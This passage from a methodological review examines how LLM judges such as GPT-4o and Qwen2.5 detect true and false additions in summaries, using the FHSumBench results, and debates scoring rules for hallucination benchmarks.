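Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared true and false additions on a larger scale in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*. To build their benchmark, FHSumBench, they took news summaries that annotators had found correct, used software to pick out names, and added a short description from the online database Wikidata after a name.

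In one example, the true version calls Belfast "a city of the United Kingdom" and the false version calls it "a city in America". The false descriptions are picked at random from descriptions of other things. The benchmark has 501 summaries with a true addition, 410 with a false one and 425 with neither.

The judge has to say whether the source supports the summary and whether the summary is true. It gets credit only if both answers are right, so a judge that notices the description of Belfast but calls it false scores nothing. Qi and colleagues compared a plain prompt, a prompt with three worked examples, a step-by-step prompt and three methods that look up evidence:

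- Knowledge retrieval gives the judge background facts about the names in the summary.
- Concurrent retrieval splits the summary into claims and searches both the source and the background facts for each one.
- Reflection retrieval checks each claim against the source first, then searches the background facts for whatever is missing.

GPT-4o wrote the background facts because a Wikipedia search covered only about 55% of the names. The researchers checked 50 of GPT-4o's entries and found 94% of them accurate. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge, with the unweighted average in the last column.

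| Method | True additions | False additions | No addition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 41% | 95% | 51% | 62% |
| Worked examples | 47% | 89% | 48% | 61% |
| Step-by-step | 22% | 94% | 73% | 63% |
| Knowledge retrieval | 25% | 97% | 68% | 64% |
| Concurrent retrieval | 48% | 83% | 48% | 59% |
| Reflection retrieval | 44% | 83% | 65% | 64% |

The methods hardly differ on average. Switching from one to another mostly reduces one kind of mistake and increases another. For example, step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o much better at accepting summaries without errors, but nearly halved its accuracy on true additions.

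The paper's overall scores understate how well the judges perform. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o's overall recall is 0.465, compared with 0.318 for random guessing. But 0.465 is the sum of the three category accuracies divided by four, probably because the calculation included a fourth combination, "supported but false", which no summary in the benchmark has. The figure for guessing is divided by three, so GPT-4o's real lead over guessing is about twice as large as it appears.

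Qi and colleagues examined 30 mistakes that GPT-4o made with the step-by-step prompt. In 19, it reported no errors in the summary. In nine, it called the added information false, and in the other two its reasoning was faulty. If these mistakes are typical of how it handled true additions, it missed about half of those additions. Concurrent retrieval corrected nine of the 19, and reflection retrieval corrected 11.

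A summary about a health study described Scotland as a "home nation of the United Kingdom", which the source didn't mention. GPT-4o detected the addition, described it in its reasoning as factual but irrelevant to the study's core details, and then labeled the summary faithful. A single case can't show how common this is, but it is consistent with the idea that some misses come from the rule the judge applies rather than from a failure to detect unsupported text.

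Larger models weren't reliably better. The table lists the accuracy of four sizes of Qwen2.5 on true additions, false additions and clean summaries, in that order.

| Parameters | Plain prompt | Reflection retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 34% / 91% / 63% | 57% / 73% / 44% |
| 14 billion | 41% / 79% / 66% | 47% / 81% / 38% |
| 32 billion | 19% / 97% / 82% | 43% / 89% / 45% |
| 72 billion | 18% / 94% / 76% | 48% / 81% / 52% |

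With the plain prompt, the two largest models scored lowest on true additions. This fits the prior-knowledge explanation, since larger models encode more facts. But a low score can have other causes. The 3-billion-parameter model got only 4% of true additions right because it labelled almost every summary as containing a false addition. Retrieval raised the largest model's score on true additions but lowered its score on clean summaries by 24 points.

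FHSumBench probably exaggerates how well judges detect false additions, because the random descriptions it adds are often absurd, while FINAL's replacements were more plausible. Every addition in FHSumBench also has the same grammatical form, which a judge could learn to recognise. For one of its two source datasets, FHSumBench removed only the false additions from the original summaries, so some "clean" summaries may still contain true additions.

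Retrieval also did badly on real summaries. On Maynez and colleagues' BBC summaries, GPT-4o correctly classified 50% of true additions with the plain prompt, none with concurrent retrieval and 2% with reflection retrieval. That set has only about 70 such cases, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

### Should a true addition count as an error?

All of these results depend on the strict definition, under which added information is an error even if it is true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also uses this definition, but Bao and colleagues grade such additions as benign because users often value the extra knowledge.

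True additions are also less dangerous than many other errors. *Know Your Audience* (2024), which examines plain-language summaries of research, notes that they pose less risk than a reversed finding and take less expertise to fix. But it found only three true additions and nine false ones, and an editor still has to check each addition to know whether it is true.

A better argument for tolerance is that it makes little sense to penalise a writer for an explanation that the task invites. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* compares summaries by people and models on five datasets. For four of them, the models' prompts forbade information from outside the source, but the prompt for SciNews, which covers popular science, invited explanations of technical terms. When the researchers checked claims only against the source, SciNews was the only dataset where the human summaries scored below the models'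 average. The human scores on SciNews recovered once outside knowledge counted as evidence.

Checking truth introduces mistakes of its own, which is the main argument for strictness. Qi and colleagues found that GPT-4o's background facts described a later time than the articles did. For text from 2016, the entry on Donald Trump described the presidency that began in 2017. Unlike a strict judge, which needs only the article, a judge that tolerates true additions also needs facts that were correct when the article appeared.

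*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes that every test specify which facts serve as the reference, what information the model can access, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. In its summarisation example, an article about a company's earnings is the only reference. If the reference also included public records, adding a true detail from those records would no longer count as an error. Scores based on different references therefore aren't comparable.

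The choice can change a judge's score considerably. With its chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4o reported about 75 errors for every 100 in FINAL's gold list, and 51 of those reports were correct. If 68% of the 49 errors it missed were true additions, then about 33 of them were. Suppose that 20 of the 51 errors it caught were also true additions.

| Treatment of true additions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
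|---|---|---|---|
| They count as errors | 51/75 = 0.68 | 51/100 = 0.51 | 0.58 |
| They are acceptable, and objecting to one is a false alarm | 31/75 = 0.41 | 31/47 = 0.66 | 0.51 |
| They are left out of the scoring | 31/55 = 0.56 | 31/47 = 0.66 | 0.61 |

The F1 scores are fairly close, but recall rises by 15 points and precision falls by 12 or 27. A judge that accepted all true additions and caught all the remaining errors would have a recall of 0.47 under the first rule and 1 under the others, so the choice of rule can easily reverse a ranking.

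For a test of source checking, the better default is the strict rule, which counts additions the source doesn't support as errors even if they are true. Annotators should mark true additions in the gold list so that testers can report recall on them separately. RAGTruth's annotators did this for additions that might be true. If the summariser's instructions invite background information, a rule that allows true additions is more appropriate, and the judge's prompt should state it.

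### Matching symptoms to tests

| Symptom | Probable cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The judge misses true additions but catches false ones | Prior knowledge, or more tolerance for inference than the annotators had | Swap true additions for false ones and the reverse, include errors it had caught, and rerun the unchanged summaries for comparison |
| The reasoning mentions an addition, but the judge passes it | An unclear rule about true additions | State the rule in the prompt and run the same summaries again |
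| The judge misses changes of meaning, as in dialogue summaries | A definition that is too broad | Replace it with specific questions, such as whether a plan has become a fact |
| The judge objects to missing details | It is assessing completeness as well as consistency | Require a quotation of the faulty words in the summary |
| The judge objects to something that the source implies | A missed deduction, or a prompt that is too strict | Show it only the relevant sentences and ask whether the statement follows |
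| The judge objects to something that the source states | An overlooked passage | Shorten the source or move the passage to the beginning |
| The judge objects to a synonym | An overly literal reading | Put the source's own word in the summary and see whether the objection disappears |
| The judge objects to a claim found in neither text | An invented problem | Require quotations and search for them automatically |
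| The judge's objections look correct but score as false alarms | A matching failure or an incomplete gold list | Have someone check them against the source without seeing the score |
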